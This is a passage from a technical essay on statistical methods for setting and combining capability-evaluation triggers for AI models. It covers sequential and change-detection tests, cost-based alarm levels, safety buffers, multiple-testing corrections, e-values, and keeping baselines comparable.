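A developer can run Wald's test or CUSUM at any error rate, but must choose that rate by other means. The customary 5% comes from fields where mistakes have quite different consequences, and a single rate may not suit every case even within one field. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2017), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which false-positive rate in drug trials would do patients the least expected harm. The standard limit is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, their example of a terminal illness without existing therapies, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, because dying patients lose more when a good drug is rejected than when a useless one is approved. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

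An AI developer faces a similar choice. A false alarm makes it pay for safeguards the model doesn't need, while a missed crossing leaves a dangerous model without safeguards.

### Deciding on the evidence in hand

Suppose testing has finished and the developer must decide now. Let a be the cost of a false alarm, b the cost of a missed crossing, and p the posterior probability that the model is over the threshold, meaning the probability after taking the test results into account. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and not acting has an expected cost of pb. The developer should therefore act when

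p ≥ a/(a + b)

*Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (Liang, 2026) derives this level as the last step of a sequential test. If needless safeguards cost $20 million and a missed crossing costs $180 million, the developer should act when the probability of a crossing reaches 10%. If both errors cost $20 million, it should act at 50%. A model with a posterior probability of 30% would therefore get safeguards in the first case but not in the second.

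The posterior also depends on the prior, the probability before testing. The table below assumes a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a missed detection.

| Models over the threshold before testing | Alarms that are real | Cleared models that are over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 32% |

When crossings are rare, most alarms are false, even though the test is right 95% of the time. As models improve, crossings become more likely, so alarms are more often correct. But if a developer runs the same test on every generation, with the same error rates, a growing share of the models it clears will be dangerous.

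### Shiryaev's rule

If data are still arriving, the developer can also wait. Waiting reduces the chance of a false alarm but adds harm for every week that a real change goes undetected. Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, showed that the best way to balance these risks is to track the posterior probability that the change has already happened.

The standard version of the rule assumes that, if the change has not happened yet, it has the same small probability ρ of happening at each observation. After each observation, the evaluator updates the posterior p in two steps. The first allows for the possibility that the change has only just happened:

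q = p + (1 − p)ρ

The second takes account of the new observation, whose likelihood ratio is L:

new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q)

The alarm goes off when the posterior probability p reaches a set level. Suppose ρ is one in 1,000 in the incident monitor, where an incident has a likelihood ratio of 3. If p starts at zero, three incidents in a row raise it to 4%, and seven raise it to 77%.

This rule is closely related to the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, because the posterior odds divided by ρ approach the Shiryaev–Roberts total as ρ gets smaller. An alarm at a total of 1,000 therefore corresponds to a posterior probability of roughly 50% if changes happen about once in 1,000 cases, but only about 9% if they happen once in 10,000. To judge how far to believe an alarm, users need to know how often real changes happen as well as the monitor's average run length.

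The best alarm level depends on how much delay would be as bad as one false alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* reports simulations in which the change has a 1% chance of happening at each observation and raises the average by one standard deviation. If each observation is one week's monitoring score, the change comes after about two years on average. Each of the last three columns adds the average delay to the expected loss from false alarms, using a different amount of delay as the equivalent of one false alarm.

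| Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm | Average delay in weeks | Total cost if a false alarm costs 10 weeks | 100 weeks | 1,000 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.2% | 6.9 | **8.2** | 19.1 | 129 |
| 90% | 5.9% | 8.9 | 9.5 | 14.7 | 67 |
| 99% | 0.56% | 13.9 | 14.0 | **14.5** | 19.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 | **19.1** |

Suppose the posterior is 85% today. A developer that thinks a false alarm is as bad as ten weeks of undetected danger should raise the alarm. One that thinks it is as bad as 100 weeks should wait, because the survey's approximate formulas put the best alarm level near 97%. If a false alarm is less bad than about eight weeks of undetected danger, installing the safeguards on the first day is better than waiting for the posterior to reach any of these levels.

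Disagreement about ρ matters less when the data are informative. Someone who thinks a change is ten times less likely needs evidence about ten times as strong to reach the same posterior, which takes about four and a half more weeks in this example. When the data are uninformative, the posterior depends mostly on the prior, and *Quickest Change Detection* notes that the rule then approaches one that ignores the observations and raises the alarm on a fixed date. If the chance of a change is 1% per week, the prior alone reaches 80% after 161 weeks. A developer whose tests can barely detect the ability should therefore plan to act by a set date, whatever the tests show.

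The rule also assumes that every week of delay does the same harm. This is doubtful if, for example, a working jailbreak spreads from user to user. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes a result by H. V. Poor for harm that grows exponentially with the delay. The best detector by his worst-case standard is a CUSUM that also adds the logarithm of the growth factor at every step. If the harm grows by 2% per case, a clean session in the incident monitor subtracts 0.09 from the sum instead of 0.11, so evidence of a change fades more slowly. Liang proves, for a broad class of continuous models, that increasing the harm from delay never makes the best alarm time later.

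### A sensitive alert and a strict confirmation

A developer can often reduce the harm from both error and delay by testing in two stages. A cheap, sensitive test raises an alert, then a stricter test on new data confirms or dismisses it.

Suppose an automated test flags 98% of models over the threshold and 20% of models under it. Experts then test each flagged model on new tasks, correctly confirming 95% of those over the threshold and wrongly confirming 5% of those under it. If the two tests' errors are independent, the combined chance of a false alarm is 20% × 5% = 1%, and the chance of detecting a crossing is 98% × 95% = 93%.

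Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are over the threshold. Giving all 1,000 the expert test would produce about 48 real alarms and 48 false ones. The two-stage design would produce about 47 real alarms and ten false ones, with only 239 models needing the expert test. It would avoid about three-quarters of the expensive testing and most of the false alarms, but miss about one more model over the threshold.

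The combined false-alarm rate of 1% depends heavily on the two tests' errors being independent. A safe model that does well on the automated test because it has memorised similar answers may do well on the expert test for the same reason. In the worst case, the automated test wrongly flags every safe model that the expert test wrongly flags, and the combined false-alarm rate is 5%. But the combined chance of a missed detection is between 5% and 7% however the errors overlap.

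Fresh data matter for a similar reason. Some alerts come from a lucky run of successes, and an evaluator who only adds a few trials to the same results counts that luck again. But discarding the earlier results wastes information. If both stages use the same kind of trial at the same price, Wald's test is more efficient because it keeps all the data.

Google's early-warning evaluations and the closer assessment that follows an alert have this two-stage form, but new versions of a model go through another filter first. Staff judge whether the new version is different enough to need a full assessment, based on factors such as its size, origins and scores on general benchmarks. A dangerous model can escape detection if any one of these filters misses it. If each of the three filters catches 95% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, together they catch only 86%. Stelling and colleagues,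 reviewing an earlier version of the framework, objected that the frequency of testing should not depend on noticing a jump in capabilities. By the time staff notice a jump, it may be too large for the safeguards they can prepare.

### From trials to months

The statistical part of the delay is often short. The incident monitor's 98 cases take two days at 50 cases a day. Wald's test needs 38 trials on average for a model over the threshold, which takes about four weeks if experts grade ten a week. But a developer also has to wait for the next round of tests, analyse the results and install the safeguards.

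Suppose a developer tests its models every three months, takes one month to analyse and confirm an alert, and needs four months to install the safeguards. If its models cross the threshold just after a round of tests, the safeguards will be ready 3 + 1 + 4 = 8 months later. To have them ready by the crossing, the developer must set its alert at the level its models reach eight months earlier. This margin is the safety buffer. If scores rise by two points a month and the threshold corresponds to a score of 60, the alert level should be 44.

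If the pace doubles to four points a month, the 16-point buffer lasts four months instead of eight, so the safeguards may arrive four months late. The developer could lower the alert to 28 or shorten the whole process to four months. More frequent testing alone can't shorten it that much, because installation already takes four months, so some of the safeguards would have to be ready before the alert.

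Missed detections also lengthen the process. If each round of tests has an 80% chance of detecting that models have reached the alert level, the developer needs two rounds to raise that chance to at least 95%, assuming independent errors. The second round adds three months, which raises the buffer to 11 months and lowers the alert level to 38 at the original pace.

Published buffers have usually covered less than this. Google DeepMind (2024), in the first version of its framework, aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It designed the buffer "to account for the gap between rounds of evaluation", which is only the first of the three terms in the example. Its alert thresholds still cover only that gap. If a model set off an alert before the safeguards were ready, the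 company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. A pause can replace the missing months of buffer, but a company under commercial pressure will find it the hardest part of a commitment to keep.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that developers set buffers in either effective compute or months, so that they have time to prepare safeguards. Both kinds depend on the pace of progress. A buffer of a fixed amount of compute lasts for less time when compute grows faster. To use a buffer in months, the developer must convert it into a test score, which requires a forecast. According to the paper, automated AI research could plausibly speed up progress so much that people have very little calendar time to react.

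With a larger buffer, the developer will more often install safeguards for an ability that arrives late or not at all. The size of the buffer, like the alarm level, should therefore depend on how harmful a false alarm is relative to a missed crossing.

### When tests understate the danger

The buffer also has to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale and order tests by the level of danger each can detect. A test-sensitivity function, r(y), describes how well the tests detect an ability at level y. The evaluator's estimate of the danger is the highest level that any test has detected.

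Their model has no false positives, so this estimate can't be too high, but it is usually too low. If the true level is Y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than y is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y

This is the probability that the tests miss everything between the two levels. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate settles, on average, about 1/k below the true level. Making the tests four times as sensitive reduces the gap to a quarter of its size.

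Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger level that rises by one at each time step, up to a maximum of 10, and a threshold of 5. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The more sensitive set detects that the level has crossed the threshold after 0.5 steps on average, and the less sensitive set after 1.5 steps. The less sensitive set misses the crossing entirely in just under 10% of cases.

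They then suppose that evaluators have few good tests for danger above level 6, so sensitivity suddenly falls to 0.1. The weaker set's chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to 40%. The more sensitive set, which would otherwise almost never miss it, now misses it about 10% of the time. If the threshold lies above the point where testing drops off, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

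The average lag does not show this deterioration. It falls from about 1.5 steps to 1.27 for the weaker set, because it includes only the crossings that evaluators eventually detect. Judging a testing programme by how quickly it detected past crossings therefore also requires knowing how many it missed.

If evaluators have no tests for the levels around the threshold, they can't detect the crossing until the danger reaches a level they do test for. If they have good tests only above level 6, they will probably still detect the crossing, about one step later, but with little warning beforehand. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

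They expect competition to make such gaps more likely. In one simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as commercial pressure grows. The estimate of danger becomes more accurate for a while, then falls far behind the actual danger just after the threshold. They also warn that a developer facing a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives and design new tests to justify the dismissal. A confirmation stage gives the developer an opportunity to do this unless it has fixed the tests and the cutoff in advance.

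The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues found it too difficult to estimate the sensitivity of real evaluations, and real tests do produce false positives. Even so, if the tests understate a model's ability by two months' worth of progress, the eight-month buffer in the earlier example should be ten months.

### Pricing a catastrophe

Setting the alarm level this way requires comparing the cost of a delayed product with the harm from, say, an engineered pandemic. Many people will object that nobody can put a price on that harm. Even if someone could, nobody knows how much one model adds to the probability of a pandemic. Bova and colleagues base their analysis on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds partly because there are too few data on harms.

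Statisticians have had a similar argument about ordinary research. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) describes critics who object that researchers can't find the best error rate without good information about the costs of errors and the share of hypotheses that are true. These critics don't recommend a standard 5% rate either, because the best rate varies so much between plausible scenarios.

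Every alarm level implies a judgment about how bad a false alarm, which leads to needless safeguards, is compared with a missed crossing, even if nobody has calculated it. A developer that acts only when it is 90% sure of a crossing treats a false alarm as nine times as bad as a missed crossing. If it thinks a missed crossing is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it should act once the probability of a crossing reaches about 1%.

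Choosing a conventional error rate still implies a judgment about how bad a missed crossing is relative to a false alarm. For example, the fixed-size test that compares success rates of 5% and 15% raises an alarm at nine or more successes in 93 trials, and its false-alarm and missed-crossing rates are each about 5%. If 1% of models are over the threshold, this cutoff makes sense only if a missed crossing is roughly 60 to 190 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of them are, it makes sense only if the two errors are about equally bad. A developer that keeps the cutoff while its models improve is giving less and less weight to a missed crossing, probably without meaning to.

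Limiting the false-alarm rate and then minimising the delay also implies a weighting of false alarms against delay. *Quickest Change Detection* explains that this problem has the same solution as minimising the total loss from both, with some weight on a false alarm. In the table of weekly scores, the 90% level is the best of the four only if a false alarm is as bad as between about 31 and 95 weeks of delay.

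This reply establishes that developers have to weigh false alarms against delay, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate of their relative harm accurate. A rough estimate may be enough. If the developer knows only that a false alarm is as bad as somewhere between ten and 1,000 weeks of delay, the 99% level is a reasonable choice. For the three values in the table, its total loss is at most about 70% above the lowest available, whereas the loss at the 80% level can be nearly seven times the lowest. Treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad is less helpful, because it would require safeguards at any probability above zero, and so for practically every model, which would make a trigger pointless.

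Deciding whose costs to count is harder. The developer bears most of the cost of false alarms, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a missed crossing, so a developer that considers only its own costs will set the alarm level too high. Google's framework says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation", but gives no weights. If developers published the cost ratio behind each trigger, outsiders could at least dispute the ratio and check whether the alarm level follows from it.

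## Combining many evaluations without multiplying false alarms

Running more evaluations raises the chance of at least one false alarm, even if each evaluation's error rate stays the same. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review, calculates that if 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model that is acceptable on all 20 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of triggering at least one. A developer that promised to act whenever any test was triggered would therefore act on most acceptable models, and its staff would soon have good reason to distrust the tests.

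### Any one, several, or all together

A trigger based on many tests can fire when any one test fires, when at least k of the n tests fire, or when the pooled evidence passes a set level. Each rule can be set to an overall false-alarm rate of about 5%. With 20 independent tests whose scores are roughly normally distributed, the first rule needs a false-alarm rate of 0.25% on each test. Requiring at least three tests to fire allows about 4.2% on each. Pooling adds up the 20 scores and compares the total with one cutoff, set to give a 5% false-alarm rate.

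The best rule depends on how the danger would show up in the results. The table compares two dangerous models. One has a single dangerous ability, which the relevant test would detect 95% of the time if run alone at the 5% significance level. The other scores slightly too high on every test, so each test alone would raise an alarm 30% of the time.

| Rule | Detects one strong ability | Detects a slight rise everywhere |
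|---|---|---|
| Any one test fires | 70% | 61% |
| At least three tests fire | 18% | 94% |
| Pooled score passes a level | 18% | over 99.9% |

The "any one fires" rule suits separate dangers, because a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous even if it is bad at hacking. The other two rules usually miss such a model, since only one of the 20 results is alarming. Pooling suits a general ability, such as skill at AI research, which should raise scores a little on many tasks. Requiring several tests to fire gives some protection against a single broken test, since leaked answers, for example, are less likely to set off three evaluations than one.

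Some dangers require several abilities at once. If an attacker needs help with every stage of a project, the trigger can require the tests for all the stages to fire. Each test can still run at the 5% level, because a model that lacks one of the abilities has at most a 5% chance of setting off that test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of setting off the trigger. However, requiring every test to fire increases missed detections. With five stages and independent tests that each have 95% power, the trigger detects only 77% of the models that have all five abilities.

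Similarly, a developer clearing a model needs no correction if it keeps a safeguard until all 20 tests have ruled out danger, because a model over any threshold would have to pass the test for that threshold by mistake. However, the developer will often keep the safeguard on a safe model. If each test clears a safe model 95% of the time, all 20 will clear it only 36% of the time. A correction is needed if each test that rules out an ability lets the developer drop a separate safeguard, because the chance of at least one wrong decision can then reach 64%.

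### Correcting for the number of tests

Most corrections use p-values. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when its p-value is 0.05 or less. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests and an overall limit of 5%, each test raises an alarm only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less. Each then has at most a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm among the 20 is at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another.

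Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the Bonferroni correction, and a less strict one due to Simes, to claims that several dangerous capabilities are absent. With Bonferroni, ruling out a 1% success rate for each of 20 capabilities takes 597 trials per capability without a single success, compared with 299 when only one capability is tested.

Bonferroni uses only the smallest p-value. Simes's 1986 test sorts all the p-values and gives each a different cutoff. It fires if the smallest is at most 0.0025, or the second smallest at most 0.005, or the third at most 0.0075, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.003, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, and the other 16 are above 0.05. Bonferroni doesn't fire, because 0.003 is above 0.0025. Simes's test does, because 0.004 is below 0.005. The test's basic guarantee assumes that the tests being combined are independent, and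 a positive result shows only that at least one null hypothesis is false, not which one.

Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure uses the same cutoffs. It finds the last p-value in the sorted list that meets its cutoff, then flags that test and all those before it, which in this example means all four. This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tests, within a chosen limit when the tests are independent or positively related. With other kinds of dependence, the rate can grow by a factor of about the logarithm of the number of tests, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025). For 20 tests, the exact worst-case factor is 3.6, which turns a 5% limit into 18%.

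A limit on the false discovery rate makes sense for a list of leads to investigate, but it is a poor basis for one expensive action because the more real discoveries there are, the more false ones it allows. Suppose a developer with 20 tests adds ten more for abilities the model is known to have. All ten produce tiny p-values, and the cutoff for an eleventh discovery among the 30 tests is 0.018. The chance of at least one false alarm among the original 20 tests is then about 31%, although the false discovery rate is still below 5%.

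All these corrections depend on which tests count as one set. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), a paper on product experiments, found that two more elaborate corrections gained about 4.5 percentage points over Bonferroni when the set contained only success metrics. The gain disappeared when the set also included guardrail metrics, which check for unwanted side effects. For a safety commitment, the natural set is all the tests that can trigger the same action, so a cyber evaluation that can't trigger the biology safeguards shouldn't make the biology tests stricter.

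### Averaging and multiplying e-values

An e-value is the value of an e-process when testing stops, so its expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Each evaluation can produce an e-value.

Vovk and Wang (2019) explain in *E-values* that the average of several e-values is always an e-value, even if the evaluations share questions, graders or data. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so it can't exceed 1. A trigger that fires when the average of 20 e-values reaches 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. A single e-value of 400 is enough to fire it, and so are 20 e-values of 20. Vovk and Wang prove that any other method that treats all the evaluations alike and allows any dependence can give a larger combined value only when that value is 1 or less, which isn't evidence of danger.

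Averaging is safe, but it doesn't let moderate evidence build up. If three evaluations each have an e-value of 3, their average is 3, but their product is 27, which would fire the trigger. Multiplying is valid only if each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier results. Independent evaluations meet this condition, as do evaluations run one after another on fresh trials, even if the first result prompted the second evaluation.

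Suppose two teams unknowingly score the same transcripts and multiply their likelihood ratios. The product is the square of the true ratio, so it reaches 20 when the true ratio is only 4.5. The guaranteed limit on false alarms rises from 5% to 22%.

A developer can combine the two methods by averaging the e-values of evaluations that share data, then multiplying the result by e-values from fresh trials. If three evaluations by the same expert panel have e-values of 9, 6 and 3, their average is 6. Multiplying by an e-value of 4 from a later laboratory study gives 24. Wang and Ramdas (2020) note in *False discovery rate control with e-values* that a modest e-value of 3 is easy to combine with the next experiment's result, whereas a p-value of 0.1 is hard to use if the later study depends on the earlier one.

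Wang and Ramdas's main contribution is e-BH, which adapts the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values. For n evaluations and a false discovery rate limit of α, it finds the largest k for which the k largest e-values are all at least n/(αk), then flags those k evaluations. With 20 evaluations and a 5% limit, a single flag requires an e-value of at least 400, two require at least 200 each, and four require at least 100 each. The false discovery rate stays within the limit however the e-values depend on one another, without further correction. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) extends e-BH to evidence that is still accumulating. Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that p-values often detect more when the assumptions behind them are true.

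### How much evaluations overlap

Language-model benchmarks tend to rank models in much the same order. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among the benchmarks it compared, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single component accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure this overlap by breaking the differences between models into uncorrelated components. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the components, then

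effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The result is 1 if one component accounts for everything, and K if K components account for equal shares. The effective dimensionality is 1.7 for a well-known leaderboard with six benchmarks and 1.5 for a function-calling test with 20 categories. Sha and Zhao treat these figures as upper bounds on the breadth of what the benchmarks measure, and stress that the figures depend on which models are compared. If 20 evaluations all had a correlation of 0.73 with one another, the formula would give 1.8.

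When evaluations are combined, the rate of false alarms depends on whether the tests make the same mistakes about acceptable models. They might share questions or graders, or they might all be proxies that respond to general ability, in which case a capable but harmless model could set off most of them. Correlations between test scores across models don't measure this overlap directly. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will correlate strongly, because models far apart in time rank similarly on almost anything.

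Even slight overlap of this kind raises the false-alarm rate of pooled evidence. In the earlier example, the pooled score had a false-alarm rate of 5% when the 20 tests were independent. The rate rises to about 17% if their errors have a correlation of 0.1, and to about 31% at 0.5. Requiring three tests to fire could give a false-alarm rate of 28% in the worst case. Bonferroni's limit still holds, but it is stricter than necessary when tests overlap heavily. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of 20 uncorrected tests raises a false alarm is about 34%, compared with 64% when the tests are independent.

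An evaluator with item-level data can recover some of the lost power. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points to the Westfall–Young and Romano–Wolf methods, which resample the data to estimate how large the most extreme result tends to be by chance. The resampling preserves the correlations between tests, so the cutoff reflects how much they overlap. These methods account for shared noise, but they can't detect whether 20 proxies all respond to general ability rather than the dangerous capability they are meant to measure. To check for that, the developer would have to run the whole set on models that experts already agree are acceptable and see how often the trigger fires.

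### Many change detectors at once

Suppose a developer runs a separate CUSUM on incidents in each of 20 product areas. If each detector has an average run length of 1,000 cases and the areas are independent, the first false alarm comes after about 50 cases per area on average. At 50 cases a day in each area, that is about one false alarm a day.

To restore an overall run length of 1,000, each detector needs a run length of about 20,000. This raises its alarm level by ln 20, or about 3.0, on a log scale. When the incident rate goes from 5% to 15%, each case adds 0.070 to the sum on average, so reaching the higher level takes about 3.0/0.070 ≈ 43 more observations. This nearly doubles the delay for detectors calibrated to their true run lengths. But the delay grows logarithmically with the number of areas, so going from 20 areas to 400 would add only another 43 observations.

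Separate detectors waste evidence if many areas change together. *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (Mei, 2010) proposed adding up the CUSUM values from all the streams and raising an alarm when the total passes a threshold. As false alarms become rarer, this method's detection delay approaches the shortest possible, whichever streams are affected. At practical thresholds, though, the unaffected streams add a lot of noise to the total.

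Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduced this noise by assuming that each stream has a probability p₀ of being affected. For each possible change point, a stream contributes

ln(1 − p₀ + p₀ × likelihood ratio)

to the total. If p₀ is 10%, a stream with a log-likelihood ratio of 1 contributes only 0.16, while one with a log-likelihood ratio of 10 contributes 7.7. Weak evidence nearly disappears and strong evidence loses little.

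Xie and Siegmund compared the methods on 100 simulated streams, with an average run length of about 5,000 and a rise of one standard deviation in the affected streams. The table gives the average detection delay, measured in observations.

| Streams that change | Any one detector fires | Mei's sum | Xie and Siegmund's mixture, p₀ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
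| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The mixture is a good default when nobody knows how widely a change will spread. It is slower than separate detectors only when a single stream changes. A developer can also run two mixtures, one with a small p₀ and one with a large p₀. When two of 400 streams changed, this cut the average delay from 27.1 observations to 22.9. The table doesn't show one advantage of Mei's method, which allows streams to change at different times, as they might if a jailbreak spread gradually from one product to another.

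Halme and Koivunen describe a simple rule for reviewers who don't have time to check every area. The reviewers follow one stream until its CUSUM raises an alarm or returns to zero. If it returns to zero, they move on to the next stream.

### Finding out which stream changed

Mei's sum and the mixture raise an alarm about the system as a whole. This is enough if the promised action also applies to the whole system, such as pausing deployment, but a developer that plans to restrict one product needs to know which stream changed. Identifying that stream usually takes longer because evidence from the other streams can't establish that it changed.

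Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, found a basic conflict between guarantees on the average run length and guarantees on the false discovery rate. A detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the user waits for the first alarm, every stream reported then is a false discovery, so the false discovery rate is 100%. A longer average run length delays the false alarm but doesn't lower that rate.

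They therefore measure "error over patience", which is the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. A user who will monitor for at most 400 observations and accepts a 5% error rate sets the limit at 0.05/400, or 1 in 8,000. They then apply their version of e-BH to one Shiryaev–Roberts or CUSUM statistic per stream. With 100 streams, a single stream raises an alarm if its statistic reaches 800,000, two streams do if each reaches 400,000, and ten do if each reaches 80,000. The streams may depend on one another, provided each statistic remains valid for someone who can see all the streams.

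Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested this on 100 simulated streams in which the average of some streams rose by half a standard deviation. The delay is the number of observations needed to identify 80% of the changed streams.

| Method | False alarm within 400 observations if nothing changes | Delay when 10 streams change | Delay when 50 streams change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
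| Bonferroni version | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| e-BH version | 3% | 85 | 77 |

When half the streams changed, the e-BH version needed only nine more observations to detect a change than the uncorrected detectors, which almost always raised a false alarm when nothing had changed. The delay is longer when few streams change, because the procedure can't lower its threshold as much.

They also tested an older method that keeps the false discovery rate at 5% at each fixed time. When nothing changed and the user reported at the first alarm, 91% of runs produced a false report. Similarly, a dashboard with a 5% error rate each week does not keep the rate at 5% for a developer that acts in the first week it turns red.

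### Should safety alarms be corrected at all?

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes standards for studies of how much AI helps people cause harm. It argues that corrections for multiple comparisons should be lenient, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm and a strict correction such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. It recommends reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values, along with the size of each effect.

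Bonferroni correction does reduce sensitivity. For 20 tests, it requires a 0.25% level for each, and a test with 95% power at the 5% level has only 69% power at that level. But if missed crossings are so harmful, the developer can choose a higher overall false-alarm rate, such as 20%, which allows 1% for each test. Without the correction, the overall rate depends on how many tests the developer runs. This also discourages testing, because every new evaluation adds another chance of an expensive false alarm.

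With a Bonferroni correction, a developer could make real changes harder to detect by adding 180 pointless tests to the original 20, so that each test would need a p-value of at most 0.00025. Fixing the list of tests in advance prevents this. The developer can also divide the permitted 5% false alarm rate unequally, for example by giving 3% to the most informative evaluation and sharing 2% among the rest.

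Most of this conflict goes away if the tests can only raise alerts. Suppose all 20 tests run at 5% without correction, and the developer repeats any test that fires, using fresh trials and again at 5%. An acceptable model sets off one alert on average, so the extra testing is small. If the two rounds have independent errors, each test has a 5% × 5% = 0.25% chance of a false confirmation, and the chance of at least one among the 20 is about 5%. Bonferroni gives the same limit, but its power to detect a single dangerous ability is 69%, compared with 95% × 95% = 90% for the two rounds. Reaching 90% in one round with Bonferroni would take about 54% more trials on every test.

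There is therefore a strong case for applying the correction only to decisions about disruptive action, as long as someone follows up the alerts. Twenty uncorrected change detectors that raise a false alert every day could overwhelm a small team, which would then start to ignore the alerts. The team should set the alert threshold so that staff can investigate every alert properly.

Some costly actions don't need a joint correction either. If each test triggers a different safeguard, and the costs of those safeguards don't affect one another, the developer can weigh false alarms against missed crossings separately for each test. The 64% matters most when any single alarm would trigger the same expensive response, such as a pause.

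### Choosing evaluations after seeing the results

Every calculation so far assumes that the developer counts all the tests it ran. Suppose each of 20 independent evaluations catches a dangerous model 80% of the time. There is a 79% chance that at least three of them miss the model. If the developer decides afterwards that those three are the most relevant, it can publish a report that contains only accurate results and no alarms.

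Leaving some tests out of the correction has a similar effect. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a paper on AI for clinical decisions, covers a case with 100 candidate systems and five tests for each. Correcting for only the 100 candidates, instead of all 500 tests, raises the guaranteed upper limit on false certifications from 5% to 25%.

Regrouping tests after the fact can also change the conclusions. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a study of language models, had 15 results that were significant before correction. Seven remained significant when the researchers corrected all the main tests together, and 11 did when they corrected the tests for each claim separately. They introduced the second grouping after calculating the first correction, so they kept the stricter result as their main one.

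Reporting the highest score from several versions of a model can also exaggerate danger, because some of the top version's lead may be luck. Anthropic reported the highest score for Claude Mythos Preview, which is reasonable when the question is what the model can do under the best conditions. But if six versions are equally capable and their results are independent, testing the best one at the 5% level has a 26% chance of a false alarm. Running the top-scoring version again on fresh trials separates better elicitation from luck.

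Developers sometimes have good reasons to drop an evaluation, such as a broken grader or leaked answers. They can drop it without biasing the result if the person who decides doesn't know whether it raised an alarm.

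## Keeping comparisons valid when the baseline moves

Most triggers compare a new result with a baseline, such as an older model's score or last year's incident rate. The difference shows a change in the model only if the rest of the measurement has stayed the same. But even a good evaluation has to change eventually, because its questions become too easy for newer models and developers replace the software that grades the answers.

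| What changed | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Better tools or prompts | An old model's score also rises when it gets them | Test both models with both sets of tools |
| Revised questions | An unchanged model's score moves | Keep some questions identical as anchors |
| Leaked questions | New models do better on old questions than on fresh ones that older models find equally hard | Use private questions and compare on those |
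| Saturation | Scores bunch near the maximum | Add harder questions and link them to the old scale |
| Changed grader | The same stored answers get different grades | Regrade old outputs |
| Changed users | The overall incident rate moves, but the rate within each group of users does not | Compare within groups, or replay a fixed set of prompts |

Most of these problems can be reduced with a frozen reference model, an older model that the developer preserves and retests alongside each new one. Apart from noise, any change in its score must come from the test.

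Suppose an old model scored 40 with the tools of its time, and a new model scores 52 with better tools. The developer reruns the old model with the new tools and gets 48, then runs the new model with the old tools and gets 42. Most of the 12-point rise came from the tools, which matters for a commitment about the pace of progress. But if the capability threshold is 50, the new model has still crossed it, since attackers can use better tools too. The old model is also closer to the threshold than its original score suggested.

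Detecting leaked test questions requires comparing models as well as question sets. If the reference model scores 40 on both the old and the fresh questions, the two sets are about equally hard for it. A new model that scores 60 on the old set and 47 on the fresh one was probably trained on some of the old answers.

When the mix of users changes, it is less obvious what counts as a false alarm. Suppose security researchers account for 10% of sessions and cause incidents in 20% of them, while everyone else causes incidents in 1% of theirs. The overall incident rate is 2.9%. If the researchers' share grows to 30%, the overall rate rises to 6.7%, although the model behaves exactly as before. A commitment about the model's behaviour should not be triggered, but one about the number of incidents perhaps should.

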